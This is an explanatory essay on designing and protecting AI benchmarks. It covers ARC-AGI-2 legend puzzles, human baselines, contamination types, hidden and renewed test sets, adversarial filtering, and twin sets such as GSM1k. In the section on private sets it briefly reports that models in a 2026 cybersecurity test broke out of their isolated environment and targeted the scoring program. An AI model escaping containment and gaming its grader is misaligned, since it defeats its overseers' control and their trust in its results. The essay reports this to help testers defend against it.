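When a test defines symbols by example, the examples have to rule out other meanings. Suppose a hole-counting puzzle has the same legend in every demonstration, with the two-hole rectangle always red. A solver could learn either "two holes means red" or "two holes means the colour of the two-hole rectangle in the legend", because both rules fit the demonstrations. If that rectangle is green in the test grid's legend, only the second rule gives the right answer, but a solver who chose the first has not made an obvious mistake. The tester should change the legend between demonstrations so that the first rule fails on at least one of them.

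Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, automated this kind of check while producing practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. In every input grid in their collection, a strip of ten border cells assigns roles such as background, object and result to six colours. The assignment changes with every pair of grids. Red may be the background in one pair and an object in the next, so a solver that gives it a fixed meaning will fail.

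Their program then tested whether the six pairs in each puzzle identified the intended rule. It collected up to eight rules that behaved similarly, along with every rule that differed from the intended one in a single element. For their main set of rules, it accepted a puzzle only if each of these alternatives gave a wrong answer on at least two of the six pairs. It also rejected any puzzle that one of twelve shortcut programs could solve, for example by copying a demonstration output or replacing one colour with another. People who write tests by hand could do the same on a smaller scale by listing the most likely misreadings of a symbol and checking that the demonstrations contradict each one.

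The collection also shows how easily developers can mass-produce material in which symbols change their roles. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 such puzzles from 12,000 rules. But training on them didn't help. Their small starting model averaged 28.96% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and a version trained on the whole collection plus 1,920 real tasks averaged 28.61%. Training on the real tasks alone raised the average to 31.72%. One possible reason is that the synthetic puzzles looked too different from real ones. The output grid matched the input's dimensions in only 10.2% of their pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. A developer with a better generator might get a different result.

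Changing the legend would also allow pair scoring on grids, where the tester gives the same grey shapes with two different legends and requires both answers to be right. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't do this. About two-thirds of the tasks in its human trials had a single test grid, and a system that solves only some of a task's test grids earns partial credit.

### The human baseline

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for coming and $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with success, which fits the claim that the puzzles require little special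 knowledge.

The foundation kept a task in its evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it. The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is based on this rule. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) points out that the figure means at least one person solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. ARC Prize's launch announcement put the average person's score at 60%. In their later report, Chollet and colleagues give success rates of 66% for single test grids and 75% when averaged by task.

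A panel can reach 100% even if its members find the puzzles quite hard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that an average of nine or ten people tried each task. If each of nine people has a 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.6%. If only one person in five can solve it, the chance is still about 56%. Some accepted tasks may therefore be too hard for most people, or may have an ambiguity that most people resolve differently from the author.

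The averages, however, probably understate what a patient person could do. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had limited time and earned money for each solution, so they had a reason to skip puzzles that looked slow to solve. The median of 2.3 minutes suggests that most did not skip quickly, but few probably spent as long on a hard puzzle as they would have without a time limit.

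### From under 5% to over 90%

ARC-AGI-2 has a public evaluation set and two hidden test sets, one semi-private and one private, with 120 tasks in each. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so their providers receive the questions. It keeps the private set for the final ranking in its annual contest on Kaggle, a programming competition platform. Contest entries have twelve hours to solve both hidden sets on four modest graphics processors without internet access. In 2025 this computing cost about $50 per submission, or roughly 20 cents per task.

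| Date | System | Score | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI's o3-preview, low setting | about 4% (estimate) | Semi-private |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 3.0% | Semi-private |
| 2025 contest | NVARC | 24.03% | Private |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Semi-private |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private |
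| 2026 contest | Fields Model | 91.25% | Private |

The first scores are too low to compare. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.0% in the March 2025 results and 3.0% in May, a difference of three or four tasks, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The scores were also low partly because the foundation had studied the weaknesses of current systems and written new tasks to exploit them. It had also removed tasks that entrants in the 2020 contest had solved by brute-force search. The tasks weren't selected to be hard for people in this way, so the gap between people and models at launch exaggerated the difference in their general ability.

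IntuitionLabs reports that on 5 December 2025 the company Poetiq achieved the first verified score above 50%. By the following summer, several commercial models were near 90%. In ARC Prize's table of results from June to November 2026, ten models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. With 120 tasks, a score of 94% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the best models reliably. It still separates weaker models, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 49.3% in the same table, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 1.9%.

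The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. The goal in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* was 85% on the private set. The foundation announced the results on 4 December, and four teams had exceeded that goal, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%, a score also given in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). This equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks; the half is possible because tasks can earn partial credit.

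GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is not directly comparable with Chen's 91.25%, because the two systems were tested on different sets of tasks and Chen's had to run within the contest's hardware limits. Chen's result is more impressive in one respect, because the best entry under similar limits had scored 24% a year earlier. It is also better protected against leaks, since no outside company handles the private tasks during testing.

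### How the leading entries found the rules

NVARC, the 2025 winner, used a small language model that wrote the answer grid directly. Nguyen and Trinh report that its developers first trained the model on 3.26 million puzzle samples, many of them variations on synthetic puzzles. During the contest, the system trained a temporary copy of the model on each new task's demonstrations. This technique, *test-time training*, lets a model adjust to the meanings in one puzzle before it attempts the answer. NVARC followed the design of an earlier team, the ARChitects, whose system generated several candidate answers and favored those to which its model still assigned a high probability when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

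Other systems wrote a program for each puzzle. In their review of the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues describe the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one task. Poetiq's system, for example, had GPT-5.2 write code for a puzzle, ran the code, checked the result and corrected any errors, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. It then combined several independent runs.

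The advantage of a program is that a computer can run it on the demonstrations and compare its output with the known answers. If the program contains the rule "two holes means red", a demonstration with a different legend will expose the mistake. The system can then try reading the colour from the legend. But a program can reproduce all the demonstrations and still fail on the test grid, as Nguyen and Trinh note.

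Their own results show how much this kind of procedure can add. They raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, from 26.81% to 44.03% within the contest's limits. They trained the model on its own successful reasoning, had it write a Python program after each answer, and divided its limited time so that every puzzle got one long attempt before any got a second. Most of the gain came from the procedure, not the extra training. With a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and a tool for checking programs, they reached 56.67%.

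*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make the corrections more precise. A language model writes its proposed rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and another program records how each part of the rule contributed to the output. The model can then look for the step where its interpretation went wrong, instead of learning only that the final grid was wrong. With this system, GPT-5.5 solved 98.33% of the public evaluation tasks, but those tasks had been online for about a year, so the score is weaker evidence than one on hidden tasks.

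Faisal's report doesn't explain how Chen's winning system worked, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Several agents, each a separate run of a language model with its own workspace, write programs for the puzzle and test them. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. This system scored 87.22% on the semi-private set using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% with the same base model.

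The difference of about 30 points cannot come from the base model, since both entries started from the same one. Frieder attributes the result to many choices about design, training and running the model, including further training on records of the agents' work. A contest score therefore measures the whole system, and is weaker evidence of whether the language model alone can interpret an unfamiliar symbol.

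### Grid symbols and words

In both legend puzzles and pronoun questions, the same mark stands for different things in different places, so a system with a fixed table of meanings will fail both. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) notes that even pixels that count as a single object in one grid puzzle may not in the next. Favole and colleagues show a grid in which two green patches are separate objects if only contact along the sides counts, and a single object if contact at the corners counts too. The solver has to work out which reading fits the demonstrations.

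The two kinds of test differ most in the knowledge they require. Understanding the trophy sentences requires facts about containers that the sentences don't state. The hole-counting puzzle includes everything the solver needs except basic notions such as number and enclosure, so a system could apply every legend correctly without knowing anything about suitcases.

Some grid puzzles don't require language either. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules and contains no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. The score doesn't show whether AlexNot solved any puzzles with legends, but it does show that a program can solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks without the abilities people use to understand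 a sentence, such as resolving pronouns.

A symbol in a legend puzzle, such as a coloured rectangle with two holes, has no established meaning outside the puzzle, so the solver has little to unlearn. But a language model was trained on many uses of "attic" and "π" with their usual meanings. A redefinition test therefore measures whether a system can set an old meaning aside, which a legend puzzle mostly doesn't test. Models trained on ARC-like material may also have learned associations with colours, but these are presumably weaker than their associations with common words.

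For these reasons, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is good evidence that a system can learn a new rule from a few examples, but weaker evidence that it can follow a word whose referent changes in ordinary prose. The total score also doesn't directly show how well a system handles symbols. GPT-6.2 failed the equivalent of five of the 120 tasks. If 20 tasks used a legend and all five failures were among them, it would still have solved 75% of the legend tasks, which is far above the scores of early 2025 systems but well below its own overall score. The foundation could resolve this uncertainty by publishing a separate score for each type of task.

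A tester could check whether the two abilities go together by writing the same key both as a grid with a legend and as sentences that state how many holes each shape has and which colour goes with each number. If a system succeeds with the sentences but fails with the grid, it probably has trouble seeing the shapes or finding the rule. A third version could state that "red" means green in this puzzle and "green" means red. A system that succeeds with the plain wording and fails only on this one has probably not set the usual meanings aside.

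## Choosing which items to publish, hide and replace

After writing the items, a tester has to decide who may see them and how long to keep using them. Publishing items lets outsiders check them for mistakes but also lets developers train on them, and hiding them makes both harder. Testers often combine the main options below.

| Option | What it helps prevent | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
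| Public items | Undetected errors and unrepeatable scores | The tester cannot take them back | Developers train on them |
| Semi-private set | Copying from the Web | Every provider tested receives the questions | A provider keeps the questions |
| Fully private set, run offline | Leaks to developers | Developers must hand over their systems | The hidden items resemble public ones |
| Items renewed on a schedule | Memorization over time | Constant writing and retesting | New items follow old patterns |
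| Items written against current models | Items that are too easy | Many attempts fail | The model used for selection is at a disadvantage |
| Items generated by a program | Memorization of single items | Writing and checking the program | Developers practise on the program's output |

### Public items

Anyone can reproduce a score on public items or check the items for mistakes. Gevers and other researchers could reject 82 of WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions only because those questions were public. The drawback of publishing items is contamination. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq noted that many language models do significantly worse on semi-private ARC puzzles than on public ones. Some of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty, since Poetiq also described the ARC-AGI-2 sets as more closely matched than the older ones.

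A tester can make contamination easier to detect by adding a *canary*, a unique string of characters, to every file of test items. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its developers probably trained it on such a file. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends canaries and notes that three widely used tests, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none.

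Canaries work only if developers look for them, and people often copy questions without the canary string. Reworded copies can also escape detection. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. Filters that look for matching word sequences missed the rewordings, and the model's score rose to GPT-4's level.

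A tester who intends to publish can also hold back a randomly chosen share of the items, as *Excess Separability* recommends. Because the choice is random, the two parts should be equally difficult on average, so comparing them later is fair. This takes much less work than writing a matching set years afterwards, but the hidden part will be small. If the tester holds back 200 of 1,000 items, a score of 90% on them has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points.

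### Semi-private and fully private sets

In a semi-private test, such as the one ARC-AGI-2 uses for commercial models, the provider receives the questions but not the answers. The provider could still store the questions and have people or a stronger model solve them, and this risk grows with each additional provider tested. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks may leak this way.

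A fully private test avoids this by running on machines the tester controls. But developers then have to hand over their systems, and companies rarely do that with their leading commercial models, so the safest set often can't be used to test the strongest systems.

An entrant who never sees the hidden questions can still learn about them from the scores. Suppose a program answers only puzzles with grids more than 20 cells wide and leaves the rest blank. Its score shows how many of the wide puzzles it solved. The entrant can change the condition and resubmit, gradually working out what the hidden set contains. The ARC contest limits this by using only semi-private tasks for the scores it shows during the competition.

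Systems that can use tools may also find answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues describe programming tests in which the correct repair was still in the project's version history, where the system could look it up. Blocking internet access doesn't prevent this if the answer is already on the machine.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and into outside computer systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key. Independent investigators concluded that the models were targeting the scoring program instead. Angulo and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that isolation can fail, but not of how often it does. A tester can reduce the risk by keeping the answer key on a separate machine and marking the answers after the run.

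### Why hiding the items is not enough

Training on the test items is only one way for a model to benefit from outside information. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination:

- *Direct*: the training data contains the item, perhaps in other words.
- *Derivative*: the training data contains the material from which the tester wrote the item, such as the novel that supplied a pronoun passage.
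- *Temporal*: the item asks for a prediction, and the training data already contains the outcome.
- *Distributional*: the training data contains so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- *Acquired*: the system finds the answer during the test.

Hiding the items prevents only direct contamination. Published reports seldom describe what the testers did about the other kinds. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. About 5% fully described how the testers had controlled for direct contamination, and none covered all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough, but full reporting is clearly rare.

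The main worry for a hidden set of puzzles is distributional contamination. It can happen when developers train a model on millions of puzzles in the style of the public ones, as described earlier. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this tuning works when the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones.

A developer who generates enough practice puzzles can cover nearly all the rules used in a test without seeing any of its hidden puzzles. Suppose that each puzzle in a test uses one of 10,000 equally common rules, and a developer generates practice puzzles from the same rules at random. After 10,000 practice puzzles, about 37% of the rules have not come up, so on average 44 of 120 hidden puzzles would use a rule that the model has never practised. After 50,000 practice puzzles, that average falls below one.

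The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for two digits without being told them. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because even a solver who knew ARC's ten colours but guessed how they matched the digits would have only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

The model had therefore almost certainly learned ARC's colour code. It could have learned this from the puzzles, from programs written to solve them, or from discussions of ARC on the Web, so its knowledge of the colour code is only weak evidence that Google trained it on millions of similar puzzles.

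Other results give the foundation's account mixed support. GPT-5.2 scored lower when punctuation marks replaced digits, which fits the account. But Nguyen and Trinh's small model gained nothing from synthetic puzzles, and the winner of the 2025 contest scored only 24% despite relying heavily on them. Larger models might gain more from such practice, and better puzzles would probably help too. Training on similar tasks clearly can undermine a hidden set, but training on many of them doesn't guarantee a high score.

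### Making private items unlike public ones

The foundation's remedy is to hide the kinds of task as well as the tasks. ARC-AGI-3, its test made of small games, has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the public environments are easier and mainly demonstrate the format, while the private ones use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones. In the example above, the hidden puzzles would use rules outside the developer's 10,000, so the rules would still be new to a system that had practiced on all 10,000.

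This is expensive. The foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate environments on 486 people, and the final sets contain 135. It also makes scores on the public games a poor predictor of scores on the private ones, which are harder for both people and machines. Developers can respond by inventing a wider range of practice games, so the private environments may not stay unfamiliar, but they still have to prepare for many kinds of game instead of many versions of a few.

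The private environments also have to differ from each other, because otherwise a developer who had prepared for one would have prepared for several. The foundation judges this by program length. Let A and B be the lengths of programs that separately solve two environments, and C the length of a single program that solves both. The environments are probably too similar if

C ≤ ½(A + B),

which means that the single program is at least 50% shorter than the other two joined together.

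Suppose that solving each game separately takes a 200-line program. If the two games have almost nothing in common, a program for both might need 380 lines, only 5% fewer than the combined 400, and the foundation would accept the pair. If the second game is the first with different colours, the same 200 lines might solve both, and the foundation would reject the pair.

The threshold is lenient, however. If two 200-line solutions share 100 lines, the single program needs 300 lines. That is only 25% shorter than the combined 400, so the pair passes even though half of each solution is the same. If A and B are the shortest possible programs, C can never be shorter than the longer of them, so the environments fail only if A, B and C are all the same length.

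Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so the result also depends on how well someone wrote them. A tester who wants to catch partial overlap could use a threshold of 25%. Comparing all 135 environments with each other would involve 9,045 pairs, so automation is nearly essential.

A test of reference can vary how context determines what a pronoun refers to. If the tester replaces the trophy and suitcase in a Winograd schema with a piano and a van, a system can solve the new sentence with the same rule about size. A schema about who knows a secret requires different reasoning. The tester could therefore publish schemas about size and movement and keep those about knowledge and promises private.

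### Renewing items on a schedule

Another approach is to accept that items will leak and replace them before the leak does much damage. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *LiveBench*, a test of about 1,000 questions in six categories, including language, mathematics and programming. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month on average, so the whole test would change roughly every six months, favouring the oldest tasks and those that models found easiest for replacement. They also waited a month before publishing new questions.

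Many questions come from recent material. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into a new scientific abstract, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. In another, the model must put the shuffled sentences of a recent film's plot summary back in order. A program marks the answers, so the test needs no human judges.

Models must be tested again whenever the questions change, because scores from different months are then not directly comparable. White and colleagues therefore planned to keep at most 50 models on the LiveBench ranking and run each on about 200 questions a month, for a total of up to about 10,000 answers a month. The project continued beyond its early stages, and *Position* (2026) analyses more recent results for 58 models in seven categories.

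The same schedule would be demanding for Winograd schemas. To replace a sixth of 450 schemas each month, a tester would have to write 75 new ones. At the rate Levesque and colleagues estimated, this would take about five days to a week and a half. Checking the items on people would take additional time.

Renewal also offers only partial protection. At any time about five-sixths of LiveBench's questions are already public, so a developer who collects training data shortly before the test could include most of them. The tester could count only the newest sixth, but that leaves about 167 questions, on which a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

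Another weakness is that the correct version of each abstract is on the Web from the day its writers publish it. A model with internet access could look it up, and a model with later training data might remember it. New questions can also leave the form of a task unchanged. White and colleagues note that they can renew many tasks quickly because a program produces the questions. But developers can write a similar program and practise on its output, so renewal does little against distributional contamination unless the tester also adds new kinds of task.

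### Items written against current models

Testers can also keep a test difficult by having people look for questions that current models get wrong. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built a website for this purpose. One of its tasks is to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Collection works as follows:

1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three answers.
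2. The writer composes a statement for which that answer is right but the model is likely to choose another.
3. The model answers immediately, and the writer can try again if it is right.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is correct.
5. Developers train a stronger model, partly on the collected statements, and the next round begins with that model.

A writer of Winograd schemas could do the same, keeping a pair only if the model fails it and people do not. Dynabench's hate-speech task included similar pairs. For about half the entries in its later rounds, writers changed the text slightly to switch the correct answer, which would let a tester use pair scoring.

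Kiela and colleagues report that ANLI, an earlier set collected by searching for failures, cost about $1 per example, compared with 50 and 64 cents for two ordinary sets. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a confirmed error. At that rate, a tester who needed 900 sentences would have to pay for more than 9,000 attempts, and errors would probably be even harder to find in current models.

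Kiela and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may concentrate on a model's odd weaknesses and produce unnatural questions. Later models may forget how to handle earlier questions, so the researchers recommend testing on questions from every round and on ordinary test sets. They accept that nobody can select questions against models that don't exist yet, but hope that a varied group of current models will be a reasonable substitute.

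The most serious objection to keeping only the questions that a particular model got wrong is that this is unfair to that model. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On the questions that the first model got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores about 80%, even though the two are equally good.

Real cases are less extreme because models share many weaknesses. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect with 18 language models. They filtered four existing tests using a version of AfLite, the algorithm that removed easy questions from WinoGrande, and repeated the filtering with each model in turn. The filtered tests were generally harder for every model. On one test, where guessing would score about 33%, most models scored between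 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%.

Filtering still hurt the model used as the filter most. When researchers selected questions with a model, that model dropped several places in the ranking, unless it was among the weakest and had little or no room to fall. No model rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, partly because so many scores were close together near chance. The human-written ANLI questions gave similar results. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa scored clearly below it.

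Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, especially when a strong model did the filtering. Some of these questions may have been difficult and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but Phang and colleagues could not tell which were which. Using several models to select the questions might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but they expected it would still favour questions on which annotators disagreed.

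The models in the study date from 2021 or earlier, but the reason for the unfairness doesn't depend on the model. Testers can use current models to find difficult items if fresh readers check each one, but they should leave those models out of the final ranking.

### Items generated by a program

A program can produce so many items that no developer could store them all, but this doesn't mean that the items are very different. Consider an invented item that defines six nonsense words:

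A *dorn* is a cellar, a *vish* is an attic, a *plem* is a garage, a *tark* is a ladder, a *gruz* is a suitcase and a *blon* is a lamp. The tark is in the dorn, the gruz is in the vish and the blon is in the plem. Priya swaps the tark and the gruz. Where is the tark?

The answer is "in the vish". Now suppose that a program chooses the six words from a list of 20. There are 20 choices for the cellar, 19 for the attic, and so on, which gives

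20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 27,907,200 versions.

In every version the ladder ends up in the attic, so a program that always gives the second word defined will be right every time without understanding the question. Putting the six definitions in a random order would prevent this shortcut and raise the number of versions to about 20 billion. But the model would still have only one rule to learn, and a developer who had seen a few examples could produce unlimited practice material.

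This is why Chollet advised against tasks that a program can produce at will. He objected in particular to producing a whole test with one fixed program, since a developer could work out how the program operates and use that knowledge to solve every task. Angulo and colleagues, by contrast, want testers to publish the procedure that generates the items, so that anyone can make a fresh set instead of trusting an old one. In their view, this counters direct, temporal and distributional contamination at once.

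New versions of a test item will reveal whether a model has memorized the old ones or learned a fixed pattern, such as that the ladder is always a "tark". But new versions from the same program won't expose a model whose developer has trained it on that program. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger when a benchmark tests how a system handles something new, while publishing the program is more useful when the benchmark checks that a system can reliably apply a known rule.

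A generator is less vulnerable if it produces many rules, some of which the tester can keep hidden. Nguyen and Trinh's program used 12,000 rules, although they built it for practice, not testing. Chollet suggested a more ambitious generator that keeps learning from the systems it tests and takes new material from an outside source such as the real world. A developer could not prepare for it by copying one fixed program, but the tester would then have to check that people can solve whatever the generator produces.

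### Publishing a randomized answer

In 2025, Ishida and colleagues proposed a way to publish a test and its answer key so that memorization of the key can be detected. The tester writes each question to have two correct answers, chooses one at random and publishes only that one. For the trophy sentence, a question could be "What is too big? Reply with either the first or the last letter of its name." Both "t" and "y" are correct, and the tester tosses a coin to decide which goes in the key.

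An honest system cannot know how the coin fell. Even if it finds the referent every time, it matches the key only half the time on average, so its expected score cannot exceed 50%. Any higher score is due either to luck or to information about the key. On 1,000 questions, the standard error at 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A score of 55% is about three standard errors above 50%, and an honest system would do that well by luck less than once in a thousand tests.

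If a system always finds a correct answer and has memorized a share m of the key, its expected score is

m + ½(1 − m) = ½ + ½m.

A score of 55% would then suggest it has memorized about 10% of the key. Memorization is harder to detect in a weaker system. Suppose the system has memorized 20% of the key and can solve 60% of the other questions. It matches the key on half of those it solves, so its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 44%. This is below the ceiling, so it doesn't reveal the memorization.

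Testers also have to allow for the number of systems they examine. If 100 honest systems all had an expected score of 50%, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one would reach 55% by luck.

The scheme is better at detecting carelessness than deliberate cheating. In the trophy example, a published "t" still reveals that the trophy is the right referent. A developer could train a model on the referents and have it choose between the two letters at random, which would keep its score near 50%. The tester can reduce this risk by choosing questions whose published answer reveals less, but a developer can always solve the questions independently.

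Coin tosses also make it harder to compare systems. If two systems solve 90% and 80% of the questions, their expected scores become 45% and 40%. The gap is half as large and the scores are noisier, so the tester needs about eight times as many questions to see the difference as clearly. To avoid this, the tester can rank systems with a private key that accepts both answers and use the published key only to look for memorization.

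### Errors in hidden items and trust in their keeper

Outsiders cannot check hidden items for faults. This matters most when scores are high, because a few faulty items can then account for most of the remaining mistakes. GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five of the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2. If the share of faulty items were as high as Gevers and colleagues found in WinoGrande's validation questions, about eight of the 120 tasks would be faulty. The true number is probably lower, since at least two people solved each task. Still, a reader cannot tell whether the five failures were due to the model or to the tasks. The tester can have independent reviewers examine the items in confidence, and can publish items once they are no longer in use.

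Readers must also trust the organization that keeps the items. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI collected from mathematicians and kept largely unpublished. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch soon acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch should have been more open with the contributing mathematicians. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for its own checks.

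OpenAI may not have trained on the problems, but access to them could have helped in other ways. For example, developers could have used them to choose the best-performing version of a model or to decide which kinds of mathematics to emphasise in training. Outsiders couldn't rule this out. A score on hidden items is much more convincing if no developer with a stake in the result has had access to them.

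The keeper should therefore state who paid for the test and who has seen the questions and answers. Before testing begins, it can also publish a *hash* of the hidden file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. When the keeper later publishes the retired items, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the items are unchanged. The hash cannot show whether someone received a copy in the meantime, so readers still have to rely on the keeper's word about access.

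## Measuring how much of a score comes from tuning

A tester often has to judge a score on a test that developers have known for years. Unless the test's makers randomized the published answers from the start, the tester can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from tuning. The tester has to vary something, such as the questions or the models' preparation, and see how the scores change.

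| What the tester does | Tuning it can reveal | Tuning it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a fresh twin set | Memorized questions, lucky variants | Practice on similar questions |
| Changes names, numbers or wording | Dependence on the exact text | Practice on the same pattern |
| Gives every model the same practice | Unequal practice | Memorized questions |
| Retests the best of many variants | Lucky variants | Most other tuning |

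Researchers have developed these methods mostly on school arithmetic. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became one of the most popular tests of language models, so it was an obvious place to look for tuning. The same methods work for tests of reference.

### A fresh twin of an old test

A *fresh twin set* consists of new items written to the same specification and difficulty as an old test. If a model scores 95% on the old test and 85% on the twin, the gap must come from something specific to the old items.

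Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote such a twin for GSM8K at Scale AI and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators read three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones that took a requested number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team dropped it if their answer differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team discarded another 170 problems to make the two sets match. The remaining 1,205 problems are called GSM1k.

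The team then checked how well GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, each did about equally well on both sets. This check is weak because these models can solve very few such problems.

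These results date from mid-2024, and the models tested are now old. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points, and the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two test sets is about 1.6 points, so chance could plausibly explain a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8.

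A model can lose points on new problems and still have learned something. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

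Memorization explains only part of the drops. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was one of the most overfit models, but it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded its reasoning steps, and this may have leaked the right reasoning to the model, though not the questions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

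Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so testers can't assume that it is still new to current models.

### Checking that two sets are equally hard

A tester who writes a twin years later has to show that it is no harder than the original. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set strict conditions for this and applied them to TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They accepted their new questions, which they call a *retro-holdout*, only after finding no significant difference in any of four comparisons:

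- Models whose training data is older than TruthfulQA score about the same on both sets.
- A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones does no better than guessing.
- People who see two old questions and a new one cannot pick out the new one.
- The questions within each set resemble one another in meaning to the same degree.

The model trained to tell the old and new questions apart was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People picked out the new question 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers then tested twenty newer models, some of which scored as much as 16 points higher on the old questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

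These gaps are probably too large to come from difficulty alone, but the comparison of difficulty is less convincing than it looks, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the sets are equally hard. Scores on the two sets differed by 3.3 points, plus or minus 8, for Davinci-002, one of the models with older training data. The difference for GPT-NeoX-20B was more precise, at 1.3 points plus or minus 2.8. But a weak model may guess at easy and hard questions alike, and so score similarly on both sets even if one is harder. Haimes and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by showing these models example questions and letting them choose several answers. A tester could also decide in advance how large a difference in difficulty is acceptable, then collect data until the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

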